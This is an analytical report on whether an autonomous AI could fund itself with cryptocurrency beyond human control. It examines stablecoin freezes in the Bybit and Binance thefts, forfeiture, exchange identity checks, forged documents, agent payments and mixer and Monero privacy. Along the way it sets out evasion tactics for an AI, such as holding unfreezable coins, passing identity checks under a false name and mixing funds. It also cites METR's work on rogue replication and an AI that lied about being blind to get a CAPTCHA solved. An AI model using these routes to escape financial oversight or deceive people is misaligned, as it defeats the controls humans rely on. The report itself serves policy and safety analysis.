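The Bybit theft is a good test of what tracing achieves against native coins, because almost all of what the thieves took was ether. On 21 February 2025, they stole about $1.46 billion from a wallet that Bybit kept offline. They had tampered with the software Bybit's staff used to sign transactions, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026).

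TRM Labs' *TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack* (2025) linked the theft to North Korea the same day. NK News' *North Korean cybercriminals linked to largest-ever cryptocurrency heist* explains that TRM had "high confidence" because some of the thieves' addresses overlapped with ones from earlier North Korean operations. The FBI (2025) confirmed the attribution five days after the theft and asked exchanges, bridges and other services to block transactions from the thieves' addresses.

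By 4 March the thieves had converted 83 per cent of the ether into bitcoin and spread it over 6,954 wallets, which held 1.71 bitcoin each on average. They used services such as THORChain, a network that swaps coins between blockchains without opening accounts for its users. Some of the bitcoin then went through mixers and on to private traders. Bybit published its own counts of the money as it moved:

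| Date of count | Still traceable | Lost from view | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2025 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| 21 April 2025 | 68.57% | 27.59% | 3.84% |
| Later (undated) | Not given | Over 60% | Not given |

The April figures come from ForkLog. The last row comes from The Defiant's *Over 60% of Assets Stolen in Bybit's $1.5 Billion Hack*, which put the lost money at more than $868 million. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) says more than $1 billion eventually disappeared, over two thirds of the total.

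On 4 March Bybit could trace about $1.1 billion of its money, and about $42 million of it had been frozen. Better tracing would hardly have helped at that point, since Bybit already knew where most of the money was. It needed the money to pass through a company able and willing to freeze it. Over the next seven weeks the frozen share rose by less than one percentage point, while the share that could no longer be traced rose by more than seven.

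### The Binance theft

The analysis company Elliptic counted 44 per cent of the money stolen from Binance as frozen or seized, against about 3 per cent for Bybit, according to Voice of America's *КНДР конвертувала у біткоїни понад $200 млн викраденої з біржі Binance криптовалюти*. The FBI blamed the same North Korean group for both thefts. North Korea denied involvement in the second.

The main difference was that 54 per cent of what the thieves took from Binance, or about $3.5 billion, was in stablecoins. According to Novaknown, which uses TRM Labs' count, Tether blocked 971 million USDT at 21:01 UTC on the first night, Circle blocked $823 million of its stablecoins three minutes later, and two smaller issuers followed within about an hour. Of the $2.7 billion frozen that night, all but about $30 million was in stablecoins.

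Ripple, which issues a dollar coin called RLUSD, froze 40.5 million of the stolen RLUSD but could not freeze 233 million stolen XRP, worth about $296 million. XRP is the native coin of the network Ripple helped build. The stolen XRP stayed at a known address for days. By 9 November, according to Elliptic, the thieves had swapped about 150 million of it, mostly for bitcoin.

The remaining $30 million included 8,426 ether on Arbitrum, a network that runs on top of Ethereum. Arbitrum's Security Council, a committee with emergency powers, moved this ether out of the thieves' wallet without their signature. This was an exception to the rule that nobody can stop a native coin. The council had no power over ether on Ethereum itself, but an agent that keeps ether on a network like Arbitrum to save on fees depends on whoever has emergency powers there.

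The thieves knew which coins could be frozen and accepted a loss to get rid of them. Novaknown, citing the analysis company Chainalysis, reports that they exchanged $325 million in stablecoins for ether worth $285 million, about 12 per cent less. They also deposited 60 million USDT with Aave, an automated lending service, and borrowed about 19,760 ether against it. Freezing the deposit would hurt the lender more than the thieves, who could keep the ether and never repay the loan.

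### Suing the money

A freeze keeps coins where they are but doesn't transfer ownership. To take ownership, a government can use civil forfeiture, in which it sues the property rather than a person. In the United States, it generally has to show that the property more likely than not came from a crime or was used in one. Anyone with a claim to the property can contest the case, and a judge decides who gets the money.

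The authorities can seek forfeiture without catching or even identifying the thief, which makes it useful against North Korean hackers. It should also work against an AI, which isn't a legal person and so presumably couldn't file a claim to the money. If no human or company filed one either, the government could win by default.

Forfeiture under existing law still requires a crime, so it fits money an AI stole much better than money it earned. If an agent earned its USDC by writing advertisements, the money isn't criminal proceeds just because software controls it. Sanctions or new legislation could provide other grounds for freezing or seizing it.

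A court can declare that the government owns a bitcoin, but the Bitcoin network will transfer it only with a valid signature. The authorities therefore need control of the asset as well as a judgment. In the Binance case, they began with money that companies had already frozen. AP's *FBI seizes $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency stolen from Binance* (2026) reports that two weeks after the theft, the US Department of Justice had court authorisation to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of the frozen total. Eleven days later, it filed for forfeiture of over $1.1 billion, according to the department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).

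Announced totals can make recoveries look more complete than they are. Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Seeks $1.17 Billion in Stolen Cryptocurrency* (2026) points out that the Justice Department's $2.9 billion figure adds together frozen, seized and returned assets. Victims have received only the returned assets.

### Taking the key

To seize native coins held in self-custody, the authorities usually have to find the private key. In February 2022, American authorities announced that they had recovered more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, that had been stolen from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016. Agents with a search warrant had found the private keys by opening an encrypted file in an online storage account belonging to Ilya Lichtenstein, who later pleaded guilty.

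That recovery came more than five years after the theft, and the keys still worked. Because Bitcoin has no issuer, nobody could freeze the coins, or stop the government from taking them once it had the keys.

An AI's key could be easier to take than a person's, because a person can memorise a recovery phrase and refuse to reveal it. If investigators trace a payment to the cloud company hosting the AI, as described in the previous section, they could use a warrant to seize both the machine and the money.

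If the AI had copies elsewhere with the same key, any of them could move the coins as soon as it detected the raid. Investigators would therefore want to copy the key quietly and transfer the money before switching anything off. If the only copy of the key were in sealed hardware, switching off the machine could leave both the government and the AI unable to move the money.

### The first hour

Moving cryptocurrency takes seconds, while freezing it requires someone to notice the theft, find the addresses and decide to act. Most of the Binance theft happened within about 20 minutes, starting at 20:05 UTC. Tether says it froze the funds within 30 minutes of the incident, but TRM Labs puts Tether's first large freeze at 37 minutes after the main transfer and 56 minutes after the theft began.

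How much escapes depends on the amount $V$ that a thief holds in freezable coins, the rate $r$ at which the thief can swap them for something else, and the time $T$ before the freeze:

$$\text{escaped} \approx \min(V,\; rT)$$

Elliptic estimates that the Binance thieves swapped about $786 million in stablecoins before the freezes. Over roughly an hour, that is about $13 million a minute. At that rate, a freeze after ten minutes would have let only about $130 million escape. Swapping all $3.5 billion would have taken more than four hours.

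These thieves were slow because they had stolen so much. Buyers for hundreds of millions of dollars in stolen stablecoins are hard to find quickly, which is one reason the thieves got such poor prices. An AI with $10,000 in USDC could swap all of it in a single transaction at close to the market price, probably before anyone had contacted Circle. A freeze that takes as long as it did in the Binance case would therefore often come too late to stop a small theft, although it is a serious obstacle to a large one.

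Automation already helps launderers, even without AI. Elliptic found that the Binance launderers created a new wallet every 30 seconds and made a transaction every 10 seconds. This led to speculation that AI agents were doing the work, but Elliptic saw no evidence of an agent making decisions, according to The Block's *Elliptic says Binance hackers swapped stolen tokens for $124M in bitcoin* (2026). Ordinary scripts were enough to work at that speed. An AI might choose better routes or react when one closed, but it could not make blockchains process transfers faster.

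Investigators can automate too. According to MPost's *TRM Labs Report* (2026), TRM Labs recommends real-time tracing and automated alerts, with people still making the critical decisions. In ABC News' *FBI blames North Korea for stolen billions from Binance* (2026), TRM Labs' policy chief, Ari Redbord, compares the theft to bank robbery at internet speed but says investigators can also follow the money in real time.

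An issuer could close most of the remaining gap by letting software freeze addresses without waiting for a person. But tracing software makes mistakes. If it wrongly merged a thief's addresses with a stranger's, as in the earlier CoinJoin example, an automatic freeze would lock the stranger's money within seconds. Issuers may accept that risk for an address that has just received a billion dollars from an exchange, where the theft is obvious and a delay could lead to enormous losses. They have much less reason to accept it for a wallet that contains a few hundred dollars and might belong to an AI.

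Investigators have more time to act on stolen native coins, but fewer options. The Bybit thieves took ten days to convert their ether and months to cash out. Exchanges had many chances to catch some of it, yet the share frozen barely changed. The Binance case is still open. On 20 November, three weeks after the theft, Elliptic could still find about $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the thieves and had little evidence that they had cashed out.

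### Coins to save and coins to spend

To avoid freezes, an AI could keep its savings in bitcoin or ether and buy stablecoins only when a bill was due. If it spent $168 a week on its language model, as in Qu and colleagues' example, and kept a four-week reserve entirely in USDC, Circle could freeze $672. If it instead kept the reserve in ether and converted only enough for each weekly payment just before making it, Circle could freeze at most $168, and usually there would be nothing to freeze.

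In return, the AI would have to accept the risk of price changes. If ether fell by 30 per cent, the reserve would drop to about $470, enough for less than three weeks' costs. The AI would also pay a fee on each conversion. An AI with a comfortable profit might tolerate these losses and fees, but one that barely covered its bills could run out of money even if nobody froze its funds.

Marino and Juels take the continued popularity of stablecoins with money launderers as a sign that issuers' controls have limits. Those limits may apply mainly to launderers who haven't been noticed. The Binance thieves gave up about an eighth of the value of one large batch of stablecoins to get out of them, which makes little sense unless they expected a freeze. Launderers who keep using stablecoins are probably betting that nobody will notice them in time, and an AI making small, ordinary payments could have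 a better chance of going unnoticed.

Suppliers like stablecoins because most of their bills are in state currency, and a coin worth a dollar today should still be worth a dollar when those bills are due. The coin keeps its value because an issuer holds reserves and promises to redeem it. That issuer is a company, so a court can order it to freeze an address. Bitcoin has no issuer to receive such an order or to promise suppliers that their payment will keep its value.

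## Whether an AI needs to convert cryptocurrency into bank money

An AI needs bank money only if a supplier it depends on refuses cryptocurrency. Regulators see conversion into bank money as the point where financial controls can reach self-custodied funds, because exchanges must identify their customers and an AI has no legal identity to offer. An AI might pass the identity check under a false name, or avoid needing an exchange by paying suppliers who accept its coins.

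### What an exchange has to check

When someone opens an account, an exchange that follows the rules collects their name and a photo of an official document. Many also ask for a selfie or short video, which software compares with the document's picture. KPMG's *Your money, their agent* points out that existing American rules on identifying customers make no exception for AI agents.

Another control, the Travel Rule, requires exchanges and other financial firms to obtain, keep and pass on information about the sender and recipient of a transfer. If a customer of one exchange sends 0.05 bitcoin to a customer of another, the first exchange sends both customers' details to the second exchange through a separate channel, because the ledger identifies them only by their addresses. Each exchange can then check the names against sanctions lists.

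If the recipient is an AI with its own wallet, no second exchange is involved. The first exchange can only ask its customer who the money is for, and the customer may not know that the recipient is an AI. European Union law requires exchanges to collect the recipient's details from their customers. Above a set amount, the exchange must also check whether the customer controls the receiving self-custody wallet.

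None of these rules covers a payment from one self-custody wallet to another. In a survey by FATF (2026), 58 of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of such payments called it high. Only 31 of 133 said they collect and assess data on these payments.

### Laws without much enforcement

In FATF's survey, published in July, 91 of 109 jurisdictions (83 per cent) had passed a Travel Rule law, up from 73 per cent a year earlier. But 55 of those 91 had not yet issued a finding or taken any other supervisory action under it. FATF describes this as "almost half" in its summary, but it is 60 per cent. Only 36 jurisdictions, about a third of those surveyed, had both a law and some record of enforcing it.

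The actual situation may be worse, because governments reported these figures themselves and FATF did not verify them. Another 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network didn't answer the survey. FATF's separate assessments, which cover all its standards for cryptocurrency businesses, rated only one of 149 jurisdictions fully compliant and 51 largely compliant.

Counting countries can also be misleading, because most of the trade is in relatively few of them. FATF (2026) states that the jurisdictions it tracks for their important cryptocurrency businesses make up about 97 per cent of the world market. Weak rules in most of the other jurisdictions might therefore make little difference to the total amount laundered.

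Offshore exchanges could still matter to an AI, which needs only one that is willing to deal with it. FATF describes offshore exchanges that seek customers in countries where they have no licence, and some that deliberately ask for less identification. Of the 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules, 39 also require certain offshore exchanges to register with them.

Even a lax exchange has to pay the money into a bank account, and the bank will have checked the owner's identity. An AI would need to deceive the bank too, or have the money sent to a person or company that already has an account.

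### Forged documents and false faces

In February 2024 the news site 404 reported on OnlyFake, a website that produced realistic pictures of passports and driving licences within minutes. *The next wave of fraud should frighten banks and crypto firms alike* (Roberts, 2024) recounts that the reporter used one to pass a cryptocurrency exchange's identity check. OnlyFake's owner boasted that the pictures could fool other companies too, but one journalist's success doesn't show how often they worked.

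The owner, Yurii Nazarenko, pleaded guilty in February 2026. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, customers used the site to make at least 10,000 fake documents and paid in cryptocurrency. The site offered American documents and passports from about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000. The case shows large-scale demand for forgeries, but again not how many got past a check.

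Laboratory tests give an error rate. Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra (2026), in *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, tested publicly available detection models on AI-made identity cards of a kind the models had not seen before. They measured the share of fakes that each model accepted:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{fakes accepted as genuine}}{\text{all fakes presented}}$$

Even the strongest models accepted more than 25 per cent in settings meant to favour security. Commercial systems may do better than public models. A real check can also include a live video as well as a picture of a card.

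Between July 2025 and January 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven companies' systems for checking identity documents, using more than 2,000 documents issued in 24 American states. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half of the systems were no better than chance at telling genuine documents from fraudulent ones. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* adds that six of the seven missed the department's standard for high performance in at least one critical category, some because they rejected too many honest customers.

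Microblink sells document checks, took part in the test and says it did well, so it benefits from making its competitors look bad. But the trade publication Biometric Update was just as critical in its article *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether AI made the fakes, so the test is better evidence about forgery in general than about what an AI could forge.

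Face checks did better in the same programme. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that 10 of 16 systems for matching a selfie to a document met all minimum thresholds, and five met stricter goals. The programme also tested 18 systems that detect whether a real person is in front of the camera. According to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*, Identy.io says its system had the best result and accepted none of the attacks.

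An exchange that uses both kinds of check is much harder to deceive than either error rate suggests. Suppose the document check accepts 25 per cent of fakes, the face check accepts 1 per cent, and the two make their mistakes independently. A false application then succeeds 0.25 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of $n$ applications succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.25 \times 0.01)^n$$

For a hundred applications this is about 22 per cent. The 1 per cent is an assumption, and real attempts are not independent, since a system that detects one forgery will probably detect similar ones. But a low error rate offers less protection against an AI than against a person, because an AI would not find a hundred applications tedious, as a person would.

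Attackers are also improving. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) analysed 17 face-swapping tools. Many were imperfect, but a few could already impersonate someone in real time well enough to undermine remote checks. Entrust's *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025) links deepfakes to one in five fraud attempts against face and other biometric checks. Entrust sells identity checks, and its figure includes failed attempts.

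An AI that opened an account under a false name would have to leave its coins with the exchange while converting them. If the exchange became suspicious, it could lock the account, and the AI could not appear in person to dispute this. A human accomplice with a real passport would pass the exchange's checks, but the account would belong to the accomplice, who could keep the money.

### Leaving the conversion to the seller

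An AI can avoid these checks if its suppliers accept cryptocurrency. Most suppliers need bank money to pay for wages, rent and electricity, so somebody usually has to convert the coins. The supplier can do this through an ordinary exchange because it is a person or company with a real identity.

A seller can take cryptocurrency into its own wallet and convert it when it likes, or it can use a payment processor, a company that takes the buyer's coins and pays the seller in bank money. The buyer doesn't need a bank account in either case, but a processor may have to check the payment or ask who the buyer is.

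Access to language models is among the easier things to buy with cryptocurrency. Qu and colleagues say that OpenRouter and AI/ML API accept it for running models, and that a growing number of cloud companies accept it for servers. They do not say which sellers take coins directly and which use a payment processor. A reseller that accepts coins and pays a model's developer in dollars effectively converts the buyer's cryptocurrency into bank money for that purchase.

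With x402, buyers send USDC directly to an address the seller has chosen. These sellers mostly offer small online services, such as data or a single request to a model.

An AI can also pay a freelancer directly in cryptocurrency if the freelancer accepts it. The freelancer may not know who the client is. ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) describes an AI that claimed to be blind so that a person it hired would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out. Paying directly is harder on large freelance platforms, because the platform usually handles the payment and decides which methods to accept.

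An AI could also buy physical goods with cryptocurrency, but it would need a delivery address and someone to receive them. FATF reports that networks evading sanctions can use stablecoins to buy weapons and drone components. Those sellers have their own reasons to avoid banks, so these cases are weak evidence of whether an ordinary shop would accept stablecoins.

Some governments prevent sellers from accepting cryptocurrency. In FATF's survey, 21 of 144 jurisdictions banned cryptocurrency and businesses that deal in it, and 12 had partial bans. Partial bans often forbid people to pay with cryptocurrency but let them invest in it. Such bans make it harder for an AI to spend its coins, though it could buy online services from sellers in other countries.

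An AI that pays its suppliers in cryptocurrency can still be affected when they convert it into bank money. If the coins came from a well-known theft, a supplier's exchange might recognise them and lock the supplier's account, and other suppliers would then have good reason to turn the AI away. An AI that earned its coins honestly would rarely cause this problem.

### What agents buy through x402

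Three sources estimate x402 payments after removing some of the traffic that isn't trade. The first is the count for Base by Ling and colleagues, cited earlier. The second is Hodge's *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), an analysis for TRM Labs. The third is Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*, which draws on a report that Visa paid for and produced with the data company Artemis.

| Estimate | Blockchains and period | Before screening | After screening |
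|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Base, September 2025 to June 2026 | $44.1 million | At most $20.3 million |
| Hodge | Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to September 2026 | $52.7 million | $25.6 million |
| Visa | Mostly Base, Solana and Polygon, May 2025 to April 2026 | Not given in the article | $15.0 million |

The periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. The groups also used different filters. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk payments from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. Ling and colleagues' $20.3 million still includes payments between linked addresses, and falls to $12.8 million without them. Visa's total comes to about 14 cents per payment, although its article describes the average as a fraction of a cent.

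Filters matter because fake payments cost almost nothing to make. Ling and colleagues calculate that someone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments in their count for about $355,583 in network fees, roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators would pay those fees. In November 2025, three wallets made 27 million payments, almost entirely to themselves, then all stopped within two seconds of each other.

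Even the genuine purchases may not come from AI agents, since an ordinary script can also pay through x402. Hodge used two tests to estimate how much of the $25.6 million came from possible agents. Under the looser test, payers qualified if their payments averaged less than a dollar and varied in size. They accounted for 7.5 per cent of the money, or about $1.9 million. The stricter test also required activity over several months and either an entry in a public register of agents or payments to more than one seller. Payers who passed it accounted for 0.6 per cent, or about $154,000.

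Both tests assume that an agent's payments vary, which Hodge acknowledges may exclude agents that buy one thing repeatedly. Ling and colleagues point out that an agent using a fixed-price service would legitimately make many identical payments. An AI that bought all its computing from one such service could therefore look like a script to Hodge, so $154,000 isn't a reliable minimum.

The goods on offer have changed quickly. Hodge found that speculation dominated in late 2025, much of it apparently by people creating joke coins, while one AI-analysis service received a burst of payments. In the first half of 2026 most of the money went through a single payment contract, and AI services returned mid-year. USDC, which Circle can freeze, accounted for 99.6 per cent of the value.

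Few sellers make much money. Of the 811 recipients in Coinbase's catalogue for Base, 624 had ever received a payment, and half of those had earned less than $4 each. Two website operators had used templates to produce more than three quarters of the catalogue's listings, and had earned about $2,234 between them.

Other payment systems for agents are smaller or rely on ordinary cards. The Machine Payments Protocol, which Stripe and Tempo launched in March 2026, handled about $25,000 in its first few weeks, according to Visa. Visa expects agents to keep using cards when they book flights or manage subscriptions for people, but an independent AI doesn't have that option.

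### A monthly budget for one model

MiniMax M2.5 is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it on rented hardware. At the dollar an hour that its developers claim for certain configurations, a 30-day month of continuous use would cost

$$\$1 \times 24 \times 30 = \$720$$

This figure may assume that many users share the hardware. An agent that rented a powerful machine for itself alone could pay much more. At a hypothetical $10 an hour, the bill would be $7,200 a month.

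An AI agent could pay $720 or $7,200 a month for hardware without a bank account or converting its cryptocurrency, if the company renting out the hardware accepts cryptocurrency. The agent would sign a transfer each week or month, and the company would convert the coins if it wanted dollars. A customer paying the larger sum might attract more questions.

Whether every essential supplier accepts coins matters more than what share of its costs the agent can pay in them. Suppose the agent also pays $40 a month for a small server to store its files and $20 for a phone number that a website requires. If only the phone company requires a card, the agent needs bank money for $20 of its $780 total, or less than 3 per cent. Without the phone number, it might lose the account through which it earns the other $760. It would then have to find another phone company, get someone to pay the bill for it,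 or work for customers who don't require a phone number.

Hodge estimates that agents moved only about $5,000 to $11,000 a month through x402 in 2026. Between seven and fifteen agents, each spending the budgeted $720 a month on a model, would account for all of it. This suggests that few agents were buying all their computing through x402. It doesn't limit how many could support themselves, because agents can pay for models in other ways.

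Larger purchases are much harder to make without a legal identity. To lease a building or order thousands of chips from a major manufacturer, an AI would normally have to sign a contract as a person or company, and the supplier would want to know whom to sue if something went wrong. Forming a company doesn't easily solve this. ACAMS Today notes that most if not all countries implicitly require a person to be involved, and that the British registration form has to include the name and address of every initial shareholder. An AI could lie on an online form or hire someone to act for it, so the article proposes requiring a human to appear in person. For now, an AI with only a wallet might be able to keep a modest model running, but it would struggle to build a data centre.

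### Whether a model could rent its own server

Even with willing sellers, an AI must be able to complete the purchase. METR examined this in an analysis of rogue replication, in which AI systems outside anyone's control earn money, acquire computing power and make more copies of themselves. The analysis predates x402's launch in May 2025. METR found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication and did not expect basic identity checks to keep a sufficiently capable system from getting hardware.

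The 2025 models did struggle with identity verification in RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute tests by Black and colleagues mentioned earlier. That result is compatible with METR's analysis, which was about a more capable system.

The Remote Labor Index shows that agents have since become much better at long pieces of work, though it doesn't test whether they can pass identity checks. A seller that uses x402 may now require only a payment, so an agent buying from it can skip the step that gave the RepliBench models trouble. This helps most with small online services, but a cloud company may still ask for an account, an email address or a document before it rents out a powerful machine.

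A more informative test would give a current model a funded wallet and no human identity, then measure how long it could keep a server running. The testers could record every failed purchase and whether the cause was the price, a request for identification or the model's mistake. They could then tell whether the AI lacked willing sellers or made mistakes when ordering.

An AI that passed such a test would have avoided the identity check at an exchange, but its payments for the server would still be on the public ledger.

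## How far mixers and privacy coins break the trail

An AI could try to hide its server payments with a mixer or a privacy coin. Either can make it hard to trace where the money came from, but both leave some evidence. Researchers have traced users of these tools mostly by exploiting their habits rather than by breaking the cryptography.

### What each design hides

The oldest mixers are custodial: an operator pools users' coins and later pays each user with other people's coins, minus a fee. An observer can see the amounts and times of payments into and out of the mixer's addresses, but not which payout belongs to which deposit. The operator can match them, and may keep records that investigators later seize. The operator can also steal the coins, and an AI probably could not sue to recover them.

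Tornado Cash, which later became the target of American sanctions, replaces the operator with smart contracts. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, describe how it works:

1. The user's software picks a random secret $s$ and calculates a commitment $C = H(s)$, where $H$ is a hash function. Nobody can work out $s$ from $C$.
2. The user deposits a fixed amount, such as 1 ether, together with $C$. The contract adds $C$ to a public list.
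3. Later, the software produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that the user knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays 1 ether to whatever address the user has named.

The proof comes with a serial number derived from the secret, which lets the contract block a second withdrawal of the same deposit without revealing which deposit it was. The fixed sizes (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether) prevent observers from matching deposits to withdrawals by amount. A new address has no ether to pay the network's fee, so third parties called relayers can submit the withdrawal in return for a share of it.

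Privacy coins hide transaction details on the ledger itself, and Monero does this for every transaction. As *Monero Traceability Heuristics* (2024) explains, each spent coin appears in a group of 16, called a ring, with 15 decoys taken from other people's earlier transactions. A ring signature proves that the payer owns one of the 16 without showing which. The payer also sends the money to a one-time address, so the recipient's usual address never appears on the ledger.

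Monero hides amounts with commitments that the network can add up. An amount $a$ appears on the ledger only as

$$C(a, r) = r\,G + a\,H$$

where $G$ and $H$ are fixed points on an elliptic curve and $r$ is a random number. If someone spends a coin of 5 by paying 3 and keeping 2 as change, the network can check that the commitments balance without seeing any of the three numbers.

Zcash makes privacy optional. Its transparent addresses work like Bitcoin's, while its shielded transactions use zero-knowledge proofs to hide the sender, recipient and amount. Shielded coins sit in a pool, and the amount is public when coins move between the pool and a transparent address.

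| Design | What an observer still sees | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Custodial mixer | Payments in and out, with amounts and times | Which payout belongs to which deposit, except from the operator |
| Tornado Cash | The address, time and fixed size of every deposit and withdrawal | Which deposit paid for which withdrawal |
| Monero | The time of each transaction, its fee, and 16 candidates for each coin spent | The real coin, the amount and the recipient |
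| Zcash, shielded | That a transaction happened, and any amount entering or leaving the pool | Sender, recipient and amount inside the pool |

The clustering rules used on Bitcoin mostly fail on Monero. Möser, Soska and colleagues (2017) note in *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* that one-time addresses prevent an investigator from inferring that several addresses have the same owner.

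### The anonymity set

An anonymity set is the group of possible senders among whom an observer can't identify the real one. For a Tornado Cash withdrawal, the set starts out as all the deposits that could have funded the withdrawal.

According to Cristodaro and colleagues, users had made 36,274 deposits in Ethereum's 100-ether pool and 34,865 withdrawals by August 2024, which left 1,409 deposits in the pool. Someone who added one more and later withdrew it would have been hiding among 1,410 deposits.

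Now suppose that a thief makes $d$ deposits, other people own the remaining 1,409, and withdrawals happen in random order. The thief's share of the withdrawals is

$$\frac{d}{d + 1{,}409}$$

| Thief's deposits | Ether | Thief's share of withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 6.6% |
| 1,409 | 140,900 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 400,000 | 74% |

In the last case, an investigator who assumed that every withdrawal was the thief's would be right about three times in four, because the thief would have made most of the deposits. The other deposits may also provide less cover than their number suggests, because some depositors may have lost the secrets they need to withdraw.

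Monthly traffic matters too. FXStreet's *Privacy coins set to take the lead in 2026* reports 5,828 withdrawals from Tornado Cash in December 2025, 531 of them for more than 10 ether. If the thief withdrew all 4,000 deposits in a month like that, those withdrawals would make up 88 per cent of the large ones.

Large sums still disappear, as most of the money stolen from Bybit did, although mixers were only part of the reason. An AI that only has to pay for its language model could hide its money much more easily than those thieves, because its deposits would be a tiny share of any busy mixing pool.

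### Tornado Cash users who gave themselves away

Research on Tornado Cash has found that many users' habits made their deposits easier to link to their withdrawals. *Tutela* (2022), which presents a free tool for measuring users' anonymity, examined 97,300 deposits and found 42,800 (44 per cent) potentially compromised. In about 18,600 cases, the same address both deposited and withdrew. In about 18,900, the depositing and withdrawing addresses had dealt with each other outside the mixer. In 16,200, a combination of deposits across several pools matched a combination of withdrawals. These groups overlap, and a match does not confirm a user's identity.

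Compromised deposits also reduce other users' anonymity, because an investigator can rule them out as candidates. *Tutela* estimates that excluding them reduced the anonymity set by 37 per cent in the average pool. A reduction of that size would cut the 1,410 candidates in the earlier example to about 890.

Cristodaro and colleagues later applied three rules to Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Polygon. The first identifies addresses that both deposited and withdrew, and the second identifies direct transfers between a depositor and a withdrawer. Together they linked 5.1 to 12.6 per cent of withdrawals, depending on the blockchain. The third rule matches each remaining deposit with the next withdrawal, on the theory that many users withdraw quickly, and raises the total to as much as 34.7 per cent.

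The lower range is more believable. A busy pool nearly always has a next withdrawal, so the timing rule will find many matches whether or not they are correct. The paper calls the rule speculative. Its abstract claims that statistical tests support the timing matches, but the test it describes compares the number of direct transfers between users with the number between random addresses, which is evidence for the second rule. The headline figure of $2.3 billion in linked withdrawals includes the timing matches.

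People moving large amounts were not reliably more careful. On Ethereum, 13 per cent of withdrawals from Tornado Cash's 100-ether pool went to an address that had also made deposits, compared with 4 per cent from its 10-ether pool. Some of these users may not have been trying to hide, since Tornado Cash once rewarded depositors with its own token.

These gaps come from how people use the contracts, and no change to the contracts has closed them. Cristodaro and colleagues suggest that developers could enforce a delay before withdrawal or show users an estimate of their real anonymity set.

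An AI would be less likely than a person to reuse an address out of carelessness, but software can be predictable in other ways. Many copies of one agent might wait the same length of time or choose the same fee, and an agent that pays its bills on a schedule would also create a regular pattern. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026), a study of Railgun, a newer privacy system on Ethereum, concludes from earlier work on Zcash that "behavioral regularity defeats cryptographic privacy".

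### Monero's decoys

Monero's early decoys were much weaker than they looked. Until 2016 users could spend coins without any decoys, and by April 2017 such spends made up 64 per cent of all transaction inputs. Möser and colleagues showed that spending without decoys also exposed other users.

Suppose Alice spends coin A without decoys, so everyone can see that A has been spent. Bob then spends coin B, and his software picks A as his only decoy. An observer can cross out A and conclude that Bob spent B. If B also appears among the possible coins in someone else's transaction, it must be a decoy there, so the observer can cross it out too. By repeating this step, Möser and colleagues identified the real coin with certainty in 63 per cent of the inputs that had decoys.

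The researchers also guessed that the newest coin in a ring was the real one. People tend to spend coins soon after receiving them, while many of the decoys that Monero's software chose were much older. The guess was right for 92 per cent of the inputs they had already solved. Those inputs were easier than average, so the researchers used a simulation to estimate the rate for all inputs with decoys, and got 80 per cent.

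A ring therefore offers less protection than its size suggests if some members are likelier than others to be real. Möser and colleagues measure this with an effective anonymity set:

$$1 + 2\sum_{i} i \cdot p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the observer makes exactly $i$ wrong guesses before finding the real coin, starting with the likeliest. If all the candidates are equally likely, the formula gives the actual size of the ring. For a ring of five under the software of early 2017, the researchers estimated that the first guess would be right 45 per cent of the time. If the other four coins shared the remaining 55 per cent equally, the effective size was

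$$1 + 2 \times 0.1375 \times (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) = 3.75$$

Monero's developers have since closed most of these gaps. They made at least two decoys compulsory in March 2016, and the share of inputs that the elimination method could solve fell from 95 per cent that month to 20 per cent in January 2017. RingCT, which hides amounts, arrived in January 2017. Its transactions draw decoys only from other RingCT coins, which could never be spent without decoys. In September 2017 the minimum rose to four decoys, and the software began choosing more recent coins as decoys, partly on advice from a draft of the study. The ring size is now fixed at 16.

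Hinteregger and Haslhofer (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Monero Cross-Chain Traceability*, checked whether Monero's privacy changes had worked. They used two occasions when Monero's blockchain had split, leaving owners with the same old coins on more than one chain. If an owner spends such a coin on two chains, it appears in two rings with different decoys, and the coin common to both is probably the one being spent. This exposed only a small number of inputs. When they checked the older tracing methods against those inputs, the methods did not do significantly better than random guessing on recent transactions.

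That is good evidence that the changes worked, but it dates from 2018. *Monero Traceability Heuristics* looks at newer leaks caused by faulty wallet software. For instance, an observer who can recognise six of the 15 decoys in a ring has only ten candidates left. The old transactions are still exposed. The ledger is permanent, so someone who finds a flaw in 2030 can use it on payments that an AI made in 2026.

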